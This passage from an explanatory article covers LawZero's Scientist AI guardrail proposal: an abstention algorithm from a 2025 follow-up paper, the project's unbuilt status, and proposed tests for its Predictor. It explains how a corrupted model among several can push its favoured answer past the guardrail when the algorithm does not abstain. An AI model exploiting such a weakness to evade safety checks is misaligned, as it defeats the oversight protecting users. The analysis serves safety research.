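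A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), shows how easily ranking returns when designers want the system to abstain less often. In one version of its algorithm, if no candidate passes, a coin flip decides whether to abstain. If the algorithm doesn't abstain, it shortlists the rejected answers on which the models agree most and releases the one with the highest total probability, summed over the models that favour it most. With three models, two of them safe, that total is the highest probability any one model gives the answer, and a corrupted model can make that probability as high as needed.

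### What LawZero has built so far

Neither the July 2026 paper nor LawZero's overview reports a trained Scientist AI or a test of its guardrail. Fornasiere and colleagues write that they are evaluating each component at increasing scales, but they give no results. In the interview, recorded before the paper came out, Bengio agreed that the plan was to build a "scrappy" system first. He said the mathematical guarantees probably wouldn't apply to it, because it wouldn't meet all their conditions.

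He expects a guardrail to need less computing power than the agents it checks, because it specializes in predicting harm. The next step is an agent built from the same kind of predictor. He said training it would probably take about as many resources as the most advanced models, which LawZero doesn't have. The agent would estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. If it then takes the action with the highest probability, it is ranking actions by their predicted effects, and its safety depends on whether joint training keeps it from choosing actions whose probabilities the Predictor gets wrong.

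Bengio and colleagues propose tests for the Predictor. Developers could check whether its answers stay the same when they reword or translate a statement, and whether it treats "*x* is true" differently from "somebody said *x*". They could also look for early evidence by fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data, although the final Predictor is not meant to start from such a model. The Scaffold needs a different test, which would compare the Predictor's errors on randomly drawn candidates with its errors on the candidates it rates safest. Researchers have already made this comparison for reward models and best-of-*n*, so the method could be used once a Predictor exists.
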